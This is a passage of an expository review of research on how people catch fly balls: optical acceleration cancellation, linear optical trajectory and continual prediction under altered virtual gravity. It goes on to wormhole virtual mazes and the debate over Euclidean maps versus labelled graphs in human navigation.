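In an experiment published in 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had eight baseball players and four softball players from Brown's varsity teams wear headsets and chase virtual fly balls around a room 40 feet (about 12 metres) square. According to Brown University, the researchers tracked each player's head and glove. Some balls flew normally, while others rose normally but then fell in a straight line, which no real ball hit into the air could do.

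The worked example shows why an impossible path separates the theories. Suppose the ball reaches its highest point, 19.6 metres up, after two seconds, then descends in a straight line at a constant 9.81 metres per second, landing at the usual place and time. For a fielder at the landing point, the ball's height and horizontal distance shrink in proportion during the descent, so the tangent of its elevation angle rises to 0.98 and stays there. Under Chapman's rule, an image that slows down means the ball will land in front of the fielder, so OAC predicts that the fielder will run forwards despite already being in the right place.

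Under LOT, a sudden change in α also requires a change in β, so the fielder should alter their sideways movement as well. Under the version of TP that the researchers tested, the fielder has already worked out the landing point from the early part of the flight and should keep running towards it despite the change.

| | Forwards and backwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| TP, with one early prediction | No reaction | No reaction |
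| OAC | Adjusts | No reaction |
| LOT | Adjusts | Adjusts as well |
| What the players did | Adjusted | No adjustment |

The Brown Daily Herald reports that the players reacted to the impossible path at once and even caught the ball. They moved forward and backward as needed to cancel the acceleration of the image, but made no corresponding adjustment from side to side. Warren concluded that prediction has little to do with catching and that the experiment had ruled out LOT.

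The players clearly reacted, which someone relying on a single early prediction would not have done. The case against LOT depends on the absence of a sideways adjustment that LOT requires, so it is only as good as the experiment's ability to detect one. A small adjustment could be lost in the ordinary wobble of a running person. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), one of whom first proposed LOT, accept that fielders cancel optical acceleration and list virtual fly balls among the evidence. The remaining dispute is about how people control their sideways movement.

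### Heading a football

A year earlier, McLeod, Reed and colleagues had made a similar change to the ball's path in football. In *How soccer players head the ball* (2008), two amateur footballers each made 480 attempts to head virtual balls that came straight towards them. On half of these attempts, the ball switched in mid-flight to a straight path, so its elevation angle stopped rising, but it still reached the same place at the same time as a normal ball.

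About 300 milliseconds after the switch, the players accelerated forwards, whether they had been moving forwards or backwards. On average they ended up 14.5 centimetres too far forward compared with normal trials, and they missed more often. One player's success rate fell from 75% to 66% and the other's from 74% to 57%. The result is especially persuasive because they would have done better to carry on as they were, so a player trying only to reach the right spot had no reason to accelerate. The ball also didn't look as if it was dropping short, because it stayed at the same angle in the player's view and grew larger, whereas a ball dropping short sinks.

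In a second experiment, four players ran between 1 and 2.5 metres to the right to head the ball. This time the ball kept to its normal path but suddenly sped up or slowed down after 1.5 seconds. The players didn't need to move forwards or back, but again after about 300 milliseconds, they moved backwards if the elevation angle had begun to rise faster and forwards if it had begun to rise more slowly, as OAC predicts.

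This agrees with the baseball experiment about forward and backward movement. The sideways evidence is less direct, because a ball that changes speed also forces the player to change how fast they run to the side. McLeod and colleagues instead plotted the two angles against each other to see whether the ball's image had followed a straight line. It never did for one player, and for the other three it did only when the ball went furthest to the side. They suggest that people have several ways of controlling sideways movement, one of which can look like LOT. That is a reasonable reading, but four players are too few to show how people in general run.

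The results also suggest that the looser version of OAC needs changing. When the ball sped up, its elevation angle was still rising at a decreasing rate, so the rule called for no correction. The players still corrected, bringing the rate back towards what it would have been without the disturbance. McLeod and colleagues infer that players remember how the angle has been changing and expect it to keep changing smoothly. The same rate made players run forwards at one stage of the flight but had no effect at another, which a rule based only on the current rate could not explain.

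On the normal virtual flights, the footballers saw the elevation angle rise at a steadily decreasing rate, as people do when they catch real balls. As with walking, this similarity is only partial evidence that people use the same strategy in VR.

### Predicting once and predicting continually

A fielder who uses TP could keep watching the ball after making a prediction, update the prediction several times a second, and keep adjusting their run. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) developed such a model in *The predictive outfielder* and concluded that it is almost indistinguishable from GOAC in conditions like those of the 2009 experiment.

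A calculation with the same example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the fielder always assumes that the ball is accelerating downwards under gravity. If the ball is at height h and falling at speed w, the time left, τ, is

τ = (√(w² + 2gh) − w) / g

On a normal flight the ball has no vertical speed at its highest point, so τ is two seconds and the fielder correctly predicts that the ball will land 40 metres from the batter. On the straight path the ball is suddenly falling at 9.81 metres per second. The fielder expects it to keep accelerating and so estimates τ at only 1.24 seconds, which puts the landing point 32.4 metres from the batter, 7.6 metres too short. So this fielder runs forwards too. A second later the predicted landing point has moved out to 37.3 metres, and it continues towards 40 as the ball comes down, so the fielder might still make the catch.

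Their sideways running need not change either. Suppose the ball will land 3 metres to the right of where the fielder started, and the fielder has kept level with it. At the top of the flight they have 1.5 metres still to cover in two seconds, so they need to run sideways at 0.75 metres per second. After the switch they think they have 0.93 metres to cover in 1.24 seconds, which requires the same speed. A fielder who keeps predicting can therefore adjust forwards but not sideways, as the players did.

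The experiment therefore ruled out the idea that fielders make a single early prediction, but not that they predict continually while assuming normal gravity. It also counts against the idea that fielders notice the ball has stopped accelerating and adjust their predictions, because they would then get the landing point right and have no reason to react. McLeod and colleagues considered a similar objection to their first heading experiment, that any strategy of continuous adjustment might send players forwards if it assumed a parabolic flight. They accepted that this might be true, but wanted to see an alternative that an experiment could distinguish from OAC. Aguado and López-Moliner later offered one by changing the strength of gravity.

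*Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes baseballs hit so steeply, and with so much spin, that the sideways force from the spin is greater than the drag of the air. Near the top, their paths can form loops or sharp points, and on the way down the balls gain horizontal speed instead of losing it. Even professional infielders sometimes run one way and then the other beneath them. The paper attributes this to optical strategies that misdirect fielders on such flights. A fielder who made one early prediction would have run straight to the wrong place, so the changes of direction are further evidence that fielders keep using what they see. But a fielder who kept making new predictions from a model of normal flight would also change direction.

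### Knowing when a ball is out of reach

Fielders also have to decide whether a ball is worth chasing, and Chapman's rule gives them little help. A fielder who is running back at half their top speed and sees the image speeding up knows that they need to run faster, but not by how much. A ball 1 metre up and 1 metre away appears at the same 45° angle as a ball 10 metres up and 10 metres away, so fielders cannot tell from the angle and its changes how much ground they have to make up. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) worked out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that if fielders had only optical acceleration to go by, they could be sure a ball was uncatchable only when they were already running as hard as they could and the image was still speeding up or slowing down.

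To test this, Postma and colleagues fired tennis balls towards six people in a large gymnasium. All six had played ball sports for at least 11 years, though none had played baseball. The balls came straight at them from 20 metres away but landed up to 10 metres in front of or behind them, after 1.6 to 3 seconds in the air. The participants were to catch as many as they could and call "no" as soon as they realised a ball was out of reach.

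Participants caught about half the balls and called "no" for about 40%. The 218 calls analysed came on average 1.4 seconds after launch and never before 0.8 seconds. Participants had not reached their top speed when they called, and often they weren't accelerating as hard as they could either, so they gave up before OAC could have given them a reason to. They never caught a ball after calling "no", but this is weak evidence that the calls were accurate, since people have little reason to keep running for a ball they have just declared uncatchable.

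The evidence does not require a new account of how people run to catch a ball, although Postma and colleagues conclude that it does. People could run by cancelling optical acceleration and use something else to judge whether they can catch the ball, such as its apparent size or a rough idea of where it will land. Still, a fielder who can tell after 1.4 seconds that a ball is out of reach must have some information about the distance or the time remaining, and predicting the landing point would require the same information.

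## Catching a fly ball under altered gravity

The 2009 experiment with straight-falling virtual balls did not rule out that fielders could be predicting continually. In *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2021) pointed out that watching the ball throughout its flight is not evidence against this either, because fielders could be using what they see to correct their prediction.

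To make prediction a real alternative, Aguado and López-Moliner needed to specify what the fielder predicts and from what information. They also had to answer the old objection that predicting a ball's flight requires a detailed internal model of physics, which people don't seem to have. Their 2021 paper describes an experiment in which expert baseball players judged when a ball coming straight at them reached its highest point. For flights of four seconds, the players put the peak about a third of a second before the ball arrived, more than a second and a half too late. They seem to have confused the ball's highest point in their view with its highest point in space. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore assume that the fielder knows roughly how strong gravity is and how big the ball is, and gets everything else from the image.

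### Flight time from two angles

The model that Aguado and López-Moliner published in 2025 starts with the time the ball will stay in the air. Suppose that it leaves the ground at eye level, z metres away, with an upward speed U. Gravity takes U/g seconds to stop it rising and the same time again to bring it back to eye level, so the flight time is

T = 2U / g

The fielder can't see U directly but can see how quickly the ball climbs in their view. Let γ be the elevation angle (the α of Chapman's rule). In a very short time Δt after launch, the ball rises by U × Δt, which at a distance of z increases the angle by U × Δt / z. The angle therefore grows at a rate dγ/dt = U/z, so U = z(dγ/dt).

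The fielder gets the distance from the size of the image. A ball of diameter s at a distance z covers an angle θ of about s/z, so z = s/θ. Substituting for U and then for z gives

T = 2z(dγ/dt) / g = 2s(dγ/dt) / (gθ)

with the angles in radians. The image supplies dγ/dt and θ, and the fielder has to supply s and g.

Suppose a football 22 centimetres across is launched 40 metres away and stays up for 3.5 seconds. Its initial upward speed is 17.2 metres per second, so its elevation angle starts to grow at 0.429 radians (about 25°) per second. The ball appears 0.0055 radians wide, about a third of a degree. The formula gives a flight time of 2 × 0.22 × 0.429 / (9.81 × 0.0055), which is 3.5 seconds.

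To work out where the ball will land, the fielder multiplies its horizontal speed by the time remaining, T, and compares the result with the ball's distance. The estimate of horizontal speed depends partly on how fast the ball's image expands, which people judge poorly, but the estimates stayed stable in simulations with more noise in the expansion than experiments have found in human vision. The fielder then divides the distance left to run by T and adjusts their speed to match, treating forward and sideways movement separately.

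The formula is exact at launch wherever the fielder stands. It can become less accurate later in the flight, depending on where the fielder has moved, so the fielder keeps recalculating from what they currently see. Unlike a fielder who uses OAC, they start with an estimate of where and when the ball will land. This could explain how the people in Postma and colleagues' gymnasium experiment gave up on balls so early.

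### Where stronger gravity should send a fielder

Suppose gravity is 10% stronger but the ball still stays in the air for 3.5 seconds. It has to leave the ground at 18.9 metres per second, and its elevation angle initially grows at 0.472 radians per second. A fielder who assumes Earth's gravity puts 9.81 into the formula and gets 3.85 seconds, which is 0.35 seconds too long.

A fielder might also compromise between Earth's gravity and the gravity actually acting on the ball:

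assumed gravity = w × Earth's gravity + (1 − w) × actual gravity

The compromise is possible because the angles in the formula also vary with the actual gravity, so the image carries some information about it. A weight w of 0.192 best fitted the paths in Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment. With that weight, the assumed gravity is 10.6 metres per second squared and the estimated flight time is 3.56 seconds, only 0.06 seconds too long.

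A fielder who misjudges when the ball will land also misjudges where. Someone who gives Earth's gravity a weight of 0.192 expects a ball that will land 3 metres in front of them to land 2.3 metres in front, and one that will land 3 metres behind them to land 3.8 metres behind. In both cases they expect the ball to travel further than it does. A fielder who relied entirely on Earth's gravity would expect the first ball to land 0.7 metres behind them, so they would start by backing away from it.

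GOAC, the version of OAC that also covers sideways movement, predicts a different pattern. When gravity is 10% stronger and the flight time is the same, the ball is 10% higher at every moment but at the same horizontal distance. The tangent of its elevation angle is therefore 10% larger, and so is any speeding up or slowing down of the image. A fielder in the right place still sees the image rise steadily, and one in the wrong place sees a stronger signal to move in the correct direction.

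| Effect of stronger gravity | Ball landing in front | Ball landing behind |
|---|---|---|
| GOAC | Runs forwards more strongly | Runs back more strongly |
| Continual prediction, partly assuming Earth's gravity | Runs forwards less | Runs back more |
| What participants did | Turned less towards the ball | Turned further away from the ball |

Only balls that land in front of the fielder distinguish the theories, because both predict a change in the same direction for balls that land behind.

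### Nine hundred balls each

Aguado and López-Moliner tested 12 people in a VR headset. They excluded one because that person's eye-tracking data were too noisy, and analysed the results of the other 11. Each participant first tossed a real football back and forth with the experimenter to get used to its size. The virtual ball then started 40 metres away and always came down 3 metres from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions. Gravity and the ball's diameter could each be normal, 10% greater or 10% smaller, and flights lasted between 3.15 and 3.85 seconds.

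Each participant faced 900 balls. The display hid each ball for the last tenth of its flight, while the participant kept heading for where they expected it to land. They pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye level, and received no feedback on either judgement.

Gravity clearly affected the direction in which people ran, accounting for about 19% of the variation. Stronger gravity turned their paths away from the ball, whether it was landing in front or behind, as the prediction model implies. Gravity also affected how fast they moved forwards and backwards. It had a smaller effect on their sideways speed, which the model did not reproduce.

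Participants pressed the button about 50 milliseconds late on average. They pressed later when gravity was stronger, as they would if they expected the ball to stay up longer than it did, and earlier when the ball was larger. The size effect also fits the formula, because a ball 10% larger than the fielder assumes looks closer than it is, which makes the estimated flight time about 9% too short. But gravity and size each explained less than 1% of the variation in timing, and size had no clear effect on where people ran. The timing results suggest that people can use a familiar ball's size to judge when it will arrive, but do not show that they use it to decide where to run.

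Both theories matched the average running speeds closely. For sideways movement, the prediction model explained about 98% of the variation and GOAC explained 94%. For forward and backward movement, the figures were about 98% and 96%. GOAC did not reproduce the slowing in people's sideways movement after about 1.5 seconds. Because both theories fit the speeds well, the difference in percentages matters less than GOAC's failure to predict the direction in which gravity changed the paths.

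The prediction model had an advantage because Aguado and López-Moliner, after fitting both models to the trials with normal gravity, gave their own model an extra adjustable number, the weight w. To make the comparison fairer, they adjusted two of GOAC's settings to the altered gravity, and then four, but it still could not reproduce the paths. Adjusting how strongly a fielder responds to the image doesn't easily make stronger gravity hold them back from a ball in front while sending them further back for a ball behind. The prediction model gets the direction of the effect right with any w above zero, so its success does not depend on w being exactly 0.192.

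A simpler explanation is that people hang back whenever a ball climbs quickly in their view. At launch, a ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds in the stronger gravity climbs at exactly the same rate as one that stays up for 3.85 seconds in normal gravity. If only the initial rate of climb mattered, longer flights should have changed people's paths as much as stronger gravity did. Aguado and López-Moliner identified gravity as the main cause of the change, which counts against this explanation.

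The difference appears only when gravity is altered. Otherwise, as in the 2009 experiment, the two theories mimic each other almost perfectly.

### How far the gravity result goes

The study had only eleven participants, although 900 trials each gave a good measurement of every one. More seriously, the participants were not really catching. They got no feedback and tended not to go all the way to the landing place. Someone who has to get a glove to the ball may depend more on the image in the last half second, when the speeding up or slowing down that OAC uses is most obvious.

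The simulated balls also met no air resistance. *Paradoxical pop-ups* points out that Chapman was wrong to think that air resistance and spin hardly affect a baseball's path, and the 2025 model leaves out both. Aguado and López-Moliner estimate that air resistance could make the model's estimates of the remaining time wrong by up to 10%, although the error should fall below 50 milliseconds in the last half second. A fielder who keeps updating the estimate could probably cope with that. But the experiment can't show whether people who assume a value for gravity also allow for air resistance.

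It is also unclear whether the assumed value comes from a lifetime on Earth. The experiment used gravity at 90%, 100% and 110% of normal, so the average was Earth's gravity. People's judgements often drift towards the middle of the range they have recently experienced. A participant who had learned the session's average would have made the same mistakes as one who relied on prior knowledge of gravity.

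Finally, the weight differed between the two tasks. A weight of 0.192 explained the paths, but the timing errors required a weight of about 0.5, and 0.192 was outside the range consistent with the timing data. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on prior knowledge once the ball has disappeared, which is when they had to judge its arrival. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs support from experiments that vary how much of the flight people can see.

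### Experiments that hide the ball

Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had already done this with a simulated baseball game on an ordinary screen. Their 24 participants moved a picture of an outfielder left or right with a mouse and clicked when the ball reached his hand. The ball rose normally, but on the way down it could continue under normal gravity, move at a constant velocity under zero gravity, or fall under double gravity. The whole flight was visible in one session, while in another the ball vanished for the last 0.75, 1 or 1.25 seconds, always after participants had seen half a second of the altered motion.

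If people assume normal gravity while the ball is out of sight, they should click too early when there is no gravity, because the ball takes longer to come down than they expect. They should click too late when gravity is doubled. The table gives the average errors for the 12 people in the first of two experiments.

| Gravity during the descent | Ball visible throughout | Ball hidden at the end |
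|---|---|---|
| None | 50 ms early | 383 ms early |
| Normal | 25 ms early | 118 ms early |
| Double | 22 ms early | 65 ms late |

The second experiment, with 12 other people, produced almost the same errors for hidden balls. The position errors followed the same pattern. People placed the outfielder too near the batter when gravity was absent and too far away when it was doubled. With the ball hidden, participants in every group and condition caught fewer than 3% of the balls, but their errors still show what they expected to happen. Bosco and colleagues also simulated flights with no air resistance and with five times the normal amount. These looked very different from the flights with altered gravity, so participants are unlikely to have mistaken a change in gravity for a change in the air.

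Experience also affected the errors. Each person did the two sessions about a month apart, and half started with the hidden balls. This half timed the normal flights almost correctly, but clicked very early without gravity and late when it was doubled. The other half, who had already seen the altered flights in full, timed the double-gravity balls almost correctly but clicked too early for the normal ones. Bosco and colleagues conclude that this second group combined what they had seen with a longer-standing knowledge of gravity. Whatever the mechanism, people's expectations about gravity can evidently change after a single session.

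When the ball stayed visible, participants moved the outfielder to roughly the right place well before it arrived, then made small corrections. This looks more like prediction than OAC, but moving a mouse is very different from running to catch a ball. The ball also moved only across the screen, so its image didn't grow as it would for someone waiting to catch it. Bosco and colleagues suggest that these differences could explain why their participants behaved unlike real fielders. The results show that people can use an assumption about gravity to compensate when they lose sight of the ball, but they are much weaker evidence about what people do when they can watch the ball as they run.

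Later work gives some support to the idea that the weight given to gravity changes during a task. In *Task demands and visual context naturalness modulate gravitational expectation during ocular tracking*, Delle Monache, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to follow a moving target with their eyes and another 32 to follow it and intercept it with a mouse. Soon after the target's motion changed, the eye movements of people who only followed it showed a strong expectation of normal gravity. People who also had to intercept it relied less on that expectation until the target disappeared. This resembles the difference between the two weights in the 2025 experiment, where people ran while they could see the ball and judged its arrival when they couldn't. The results also suggest that the weight depends on the task, so there may be no single weight to measure.

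In *Interception of visible and occluded ballistic trajectories* (2026), Delle Monache, Paolocci and colleagues looked for the gravity assumption in the brain. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt particular brain areas for a fraction of a second while 13 people intercepted on-screen balls that moved with or without the effect of gravity. They concluded that one area at the front of the brain, which has links to the sense of balance, helps combine visual predictions with stored information about gravity. Such evidence is useful because theories that predict the same behaviour may still differ about which brain areas matter. Like the other screen experiments, this one did not test people running to catch a ball.

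### A simulated fielder that satisfies every rule

The theories so far begin with a method and ask whether people use it. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, instead gave a simulated fielder a goal and had a computer work out the best way to reach it. Their fielder has an imperfect view of the ball, which is sharpest at the centre of its gaze and reaches it after a delay. From what it has seen, it maintains an estimate of the positions and velocities of the ball and itself, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses where to run and where to look so as to minimise

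cost = w₀ × (distance from the ball at the end)² + w₁ × (uncertainty at the end) + w₂ × (uncertainty along the way) + effort

The numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. The fielder plans all its movements up to the catch, carries out only the first, looks again and makes a new plan. Belousov and colleagues based the fielder's top speed on Usain Bolt's sprinting and its slower backward speed on world records for running backwards.

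They first tested the model on an ordinary catch, with a ball that travelled 15 metres in three seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the fielder started. The fielder kept its eyes on the ball and ran along a slightly curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, as OAC requires, the fielder turned as GOAC requires, and the ball's image followed the straight line that LOT requires. All the rules held about as closely as they had in the original experiments with people. Yet the model neither observes nor represents any of the angles in the rules. Rothkopf, who also worked on the original model, and Hayhoe emphasise this in *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025).

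A straight optical path in a film of a real catch is no better evidence for linear optical trajectory (LOT) theory than a steadily rising tangent of the ball's elevation angle is for optical acceleration cancellation (OAC). The simulated fielder might also have run forwards under the ball that fell straight down in the 2009 experiment, because it continually predicts the ball's path and assumes that path is a parabola, but Belousov and colleagues did not simulate that flight.

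This account is a direct rival of OAC only in some situations. Belousov and colleagues describe it as an explanation at the computational level, the top of Marr's three levels, which concerns what a system achieves and why. A person might achieve nearly the same result by cancelling optical acceleration, in which case both accounts would be right about easy catches. The model also starts from positions in space and does not explain how a fielder gets them from an image, a gap that Aguado and López-Moliner's formula could fill.

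The accounts make different predictions when the fielder can't reach the ball in time while watching it. Belousov and colleagues simulated a ball that would land about 14 metres away in three seconds, too far for the fielder to reach by running backwards or sideways. The best plan was to turn away, run at full speed and look back later, much as Willie Mays did in 1954. None of the visual rules described this catch, even in its final moments, when the fielder was watching the ball again. The simulated fielder ran straight to the landing place if the ball's flight was predictable and the fielder's reactions were slow, but looked back several times on the way if the flight was less predictable.

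Belousov and colleagues did not compare these catches with human data. In the reviews NIPS (2016) released with the paper, one reviewer also asked how much the results depended on the model's many adjustable settings, and doubted that turning away required prediction, since a fielder could follow a simple rule such as running forwards whenever an angle changes too quickly. That rule could explain why the fielder turns, but it would also have to explain how the fielder knows where to run without seeing the ball.

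### Which explanations remain

The 2009 experiment had already ruled out the theory that people rely on a single early prediction, and it left LOT with little support. In the altered-gravity experiment, people made far smaller errors than they would have made by relying entirely on Earth's gravity, so they probably don't. GOAC, at least in the forms tested, can't explain the paths under altered gravity, but this conclusion is less secure than the rejection of a single early prediction because it rests on one experiment with 11 people. Continual prediction explains both sets of results best, but people may still cancel optical acceleration when they can see the ball clearly, and predict when they can't.

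Repeating the experiment with gravity at 100%, 110% and 120% of Earth's strength would show where people get the value they assume. They should be most accurate at 100% if they rely on prior knowledge of Earth's gravity, and at 110% if they learn the average of the session. Participants should also see the ball until it arrives and find out whether they caught it, so that they have good reason to use the image.

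In *Adaptation of Catching Behavior and Its Spillover to Fall Prediction*, Maekawa and Saiki set out to test whether people who adapt to catching in altered gravity also change their estimates of how long an object takes to fall. If their estimates change, these people have probably revised a general assumption about gravity, but if only their catching changes, they may have learnt a new response to that kind of motion.

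To separate prediction from visual rules more directly, Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest using a ball that comes from behind the fielder and passes overhead. Their model, unlike the visual rules, predicts that the fielder will switch between looking at the ball and looking where they are going. The reviewer's simple rule about when to turn could still explain this result, so an experimenter could also hide the ball in VR while the fielder's back is turned, and alter gravity on some flights. A fielder who predicts should keep running towards a definite place, which should be wrong by an amount that depends on the gravity they assume. A fielder who only responds to the image would have nothing to guide them until the ball reappeared.

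## Finding the way through a maze that cannot exist

People who move to a new town get to know it over months, usually seeing one street at a time. They use what they have learnt to find a way round a closed road or point towards a station they can't see. Researchers disagree about what form this knowledge takes.

A person with a Euclidean map gives every place one position in a single consistent coordinate system, as a printed street plan does. They could build the map by path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up the distances and turns of a walk. A person with a purely topological graph knows only which places have a path between them, much as an underground railway diagram shows only which stations are connected. A labelled graph is the same network with an approximate length for each path and an approximate angle for each junction. These lengths and angles need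 not be consistent with one another. Someone might remember three straight streets that form a triangle as 100, 100 and 300 metres long, although nobody could draw that triangle on flat paper.

In an ordinary town, the map and the labelled graph lead to much the same behaviour. Suppose someone walks 300 metres north from the station to the church, then turns right and walks 400 metres to the library. On a map, the library is 500 metres from the station, 53° east of north. A person with a labelled graph can calculate the same distance and direction from the two legs and the turn when they need a shortcut. Only the topological graph is clearly inadequate, because it contains no lengths or angles from which to work out a direction.

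People's mistakes don't settle the matter either. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, review studies in which people misjudged the directions of familiar places by 20° to 100°, remembered junctions as closer to right angles than they were, and gave different distances for the same journey in opposite directions. Supporters of the map theory can attribute even these mistakes to noise, because they have never specified how accurate the map should be.

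### A hedge maze with two wormholes

Warren and colleagues therefore asked what people learn from a place that no accurate map could represent. Their participants wore a headset and walked around a virtual hedge maze 11 metres square. Corridors led from a home position to eight objects, including a cactus, a bookcase and a well, and participants could see only one object at a time. Two of the corridors contained a "wormhole", an invisible portal. When someone walked through it, the program rotated the whole maze by 90°, which put them in a different corridor 6 or 10 metres away. The hedges looked the same on both sides of the portal, so the walker carried on.

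A simplified layout shows how this changes a shortcut. The cactus is 4 metres north of home, and the bookcase is 4 metres west of home. A portal one metre north of the bookcase leads to a spot one metre west of the cactus. Someone who walks north from the bookcase reaches the portal after one metre. The maze then turns around them so that the corridor that ran east now runs north, and they reach the cactus after another metre. They have walked two metres due north, although the cactus was originally 5.7 metres to the north-east.

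The hedges then vanish, and the person has to walk straight from the bookcase to the cactus. On a Euclidean map based on the corridors from home, the cactus is to the north-east. Someone using a labelled graph adds up the shortest path they know, which is two metres north, so they set off north, 45° to the left of the map's direction. On the way back, someone using the map heads south-west, while someone using the labelled graph heads west, because the wormhole corridor leaves the cactus in that direction.

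| | Learning the maze | Bookcase to cactus | Cactus to bookcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean map | Harder than an ordinary maze | North-east | South-west |
| Topological graph | No harder | No consistent direction | No consistent direction |
| Labelled graph | No harder | North | West |

The two shortcuts point in exactly opposite directions on the map, but under the labelled graph they are 90° away from being opposite. The real maze had a different layout, but Warren and colleagues derived the same figures for it, an error of 45° on each shortcut and a mismatch of 90° between the two directions.

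### Shortcuts that bend towards the wormhole

In the first experiment, 20 people learnt the wormhole maze and 19 learnt an ordinary version with the same corridors. They explored for eight minutes, then practised walking from home to each object until they could find it within 30 seconds. The direct corridors from home contained no wormholes, so everyone had consistent information about where the objects were. Another 13 people failed to learn the maze in time, seven of them in the wormhole version, so the results come from fairly competent navigators.

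The wormhole maze was about as easy to learn as the ordinary one. Participants needed an average of 1.77 practice trials per object in the wormhole maze and 1.61 in the ordinary one. The Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 3 to 1, which is modest evidence against the map theory's prediction.

Half of each group then walked between pairs of objects inside the corridors. Those in the wormhole maze took the wormhole route on 84% of the relevant trials, compared with 28% for the corresponding route in the ordinary maze. Their paths averaged 6.4 metres instead of 12.3. This suggests that people had learnt how long the corridors were, but someone who only counted junctions might have made the same choices. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to an earlier experiment in which people preferred the shorter of two routes with the same number of junctions.

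The other half took shortcuts. Each walked to a starting object, the hedges disappeared, and they walked across bare ground to where they thought the target was. Their average error was 4° in the ordinary maze. In the wormhole maze it was 37° towards the wormhole, or 83% of the predicted 45°. The directions they took from one object to another and back again were 75° away from being opposite, compared with 9° in the ordinary maze. Directions this consistent rule out a purely topological graph.

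Warren and colleagues report that the Bayes factor for the labelled graph over the Euclidean map was above 100. The evidence was in fact far stronger than that. They assumed that errors form a bell-shaped curve around a circle, with a concentration of 35.1, which corresponds to a spread of about 10°. For one participant with an average error of 37.4°, the factor is

exp{35.1 × [cos(45° − 37.4°) − cos(37.4°)]} ≈ 980

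and the factors for ten participants multiply. However, the map in this comparison was one with every object in its true position. A map with objects in the wrong positions was not among the theories compared.

The second experiment tested whether the wormholes could reverse the order of objects in one person's memory. Eleven people learnt the wormhole maze over two sessions and took shortcuts from the same place to three neighbouring targets. The middle target, called the probe, was near a wormhole exit. The wormhole should shift the probe towards one neighbour and away from the other.

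When participants started near the wormhole's entrance, their shortcuts to the probe were off by an average of 42°, again close to 45°. In 66% of the 44 cases (four sets of targets for each of 11 people), the shift carried the probe past its neighbour, so participants remembered the two objects in the wrong order. A map that only stretched the true layout smoothly could not produce this reversal, which Warren and colleagues call a fold. They call the gap that opens on the other side a rip.

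The Bayes factor again exceeded 100, but Warren and colleagues averaged the errors for the three targets before comparing the theories. The labelled graph predicted errors of 45°, 0° and 0°, an average of 15°. The actual errors were 42°, 16° and −22°, an average of 12°. The close match between the averages hides the large errors on shortcuts to the neighbours, which neither theory had predicted.

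Only one person in the two experiments reported anything odd about the maze, describing "wrinkles" in it. Warren and colleagues think the others noticed nothing because of how people correct their path integration. Someone who reaches the cactus through the wormhole has, in principle, enough information to work out that it has moved. But when they recognise the cactus, they restart their path integration from there and lose the evidence that it moved. Warren developed this view in *Non-Euclidean navigation* (2019), arguing that landmarks reset path integration so often that people never combine their local measurements into a consistent map.

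Warren and colleagues also considered whether people might have a distorted map, and rejected the idea for two reasons. First, even a distorted map gives each object only one position, but participants walked from home to the cactus without difficulty and then, starting from the bookcase, headed for a point 6 metres from where they had found it. Second, if people had averaged the cactus's two positions, their shortcuts should have fallen about midway between the two predictions, but the wormholes had 83% of the predicted effect in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

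### Whether the map theory had made a prediction

Widdowson and Wang (2022), in *Human spatial learning strategies in wormhole virtual environments*, object that an impossible maze has no single Euclidean map. Anyone who tries to make one has to get something wrong, and the map theory doesn't predict which mistakes they will make. The prediction that shortcuts would head for an object's true position therefore came from an auxiliary assumption about those mistakes.

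The example is a closed tunnel with corners O, C, B, A and P. A walker starts at O, at (0, 0), and goes through C, B and A, then past a landmark, H, to P, at (0, 2), with coordinates in metres. The last stretch from P back to O should be 2 metres long, but a wormhole moves the walker from P to (0, 1) without their noticing, so they reach O after one metre. Path integration puts them a metre short of O, but they can see that they have arrived.

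The walker can resolve the conflict by deciding that they misjudged the length of the last stretch and leaving every other place where it was. Or they can trust all the lengths and decide that they misjudged the corners. The side from P to O is then only one metre long, so A and C must also be about a metre apart. The two tunnels that join them at B are each a metre long, so B has to bend inwards. The table shows the resulting maps, with directions from H measured anticlockwise from east.

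| Place | Position if the last stretch is wrong | Direction from H | Position if the corners are wrong | Direction from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (−1, 2) | – | (−1, 1) | – |
| A | (−1.5, 2) | 180° | (−1.5, 1) | 180° |
| B | (−1.4, 1) | 248° | (−0.6, 0.5) | 309° |
| C | (−1.5, 0) | 256° | (−1.5, 0) | 243° |

Someone who turns anticlockwise at H will point to A, B and C in that order if they have the first map, and to A, C and B if they have the second. The second map is wrong about the tunnel but still Euclidean, and it produces the reversal that Warren and colleagues had treated as evidence against a map. Widdowson and Wang add that people could make such corrections unconsciously, so failing to notice the wormholes doesn't show that someone has no map.

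They also argue that an object's "true" position in a wormhole maze is arbitrary. A programmer can cut off a piece of the maze at one end of a wormhole and attach it at the other end. The walker's experience stays the same, but the objects on that piece have new coordinates, and the supposedly correct shortcuts to them have new directions. This is less of a problem for Warren and colleagues' maze than for the tunnel, because a wormhole-free corridor led from home to every object and fixed its position relative to home. But a person still had to reconcile those corridors with the short routes through the wormholes, and the map theory didn't specify how.

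To see what corrections people make, Widdowson and Wang had 29 people explore four square tunnels on a desktop computer and place the landmarks on a blank canvas. One tunnel was ordinary, one had a side that a wormhole shortened by half, and two had a side lengthened by half. Some people kept the corners close to 90° and got the lengths wrong, while others did the opposite. In the shortened tunnel, the correlation between the two kinds of error was −0.79. People who kept the angles in one impossible tunnel tended to keep them in the others.

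Everyone had to draw a flat map, so the drawings can't show whether people had one in their heads, and Widdowson and Wang don't claim otherwise. The study does show that the map theory needs different predictions for different people. It also suggests that drawings could help supply those predictions, since the way a person draws one impossible place gives some indication of how they would distort another.

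### Fitting a distorted map to the same shortcuts

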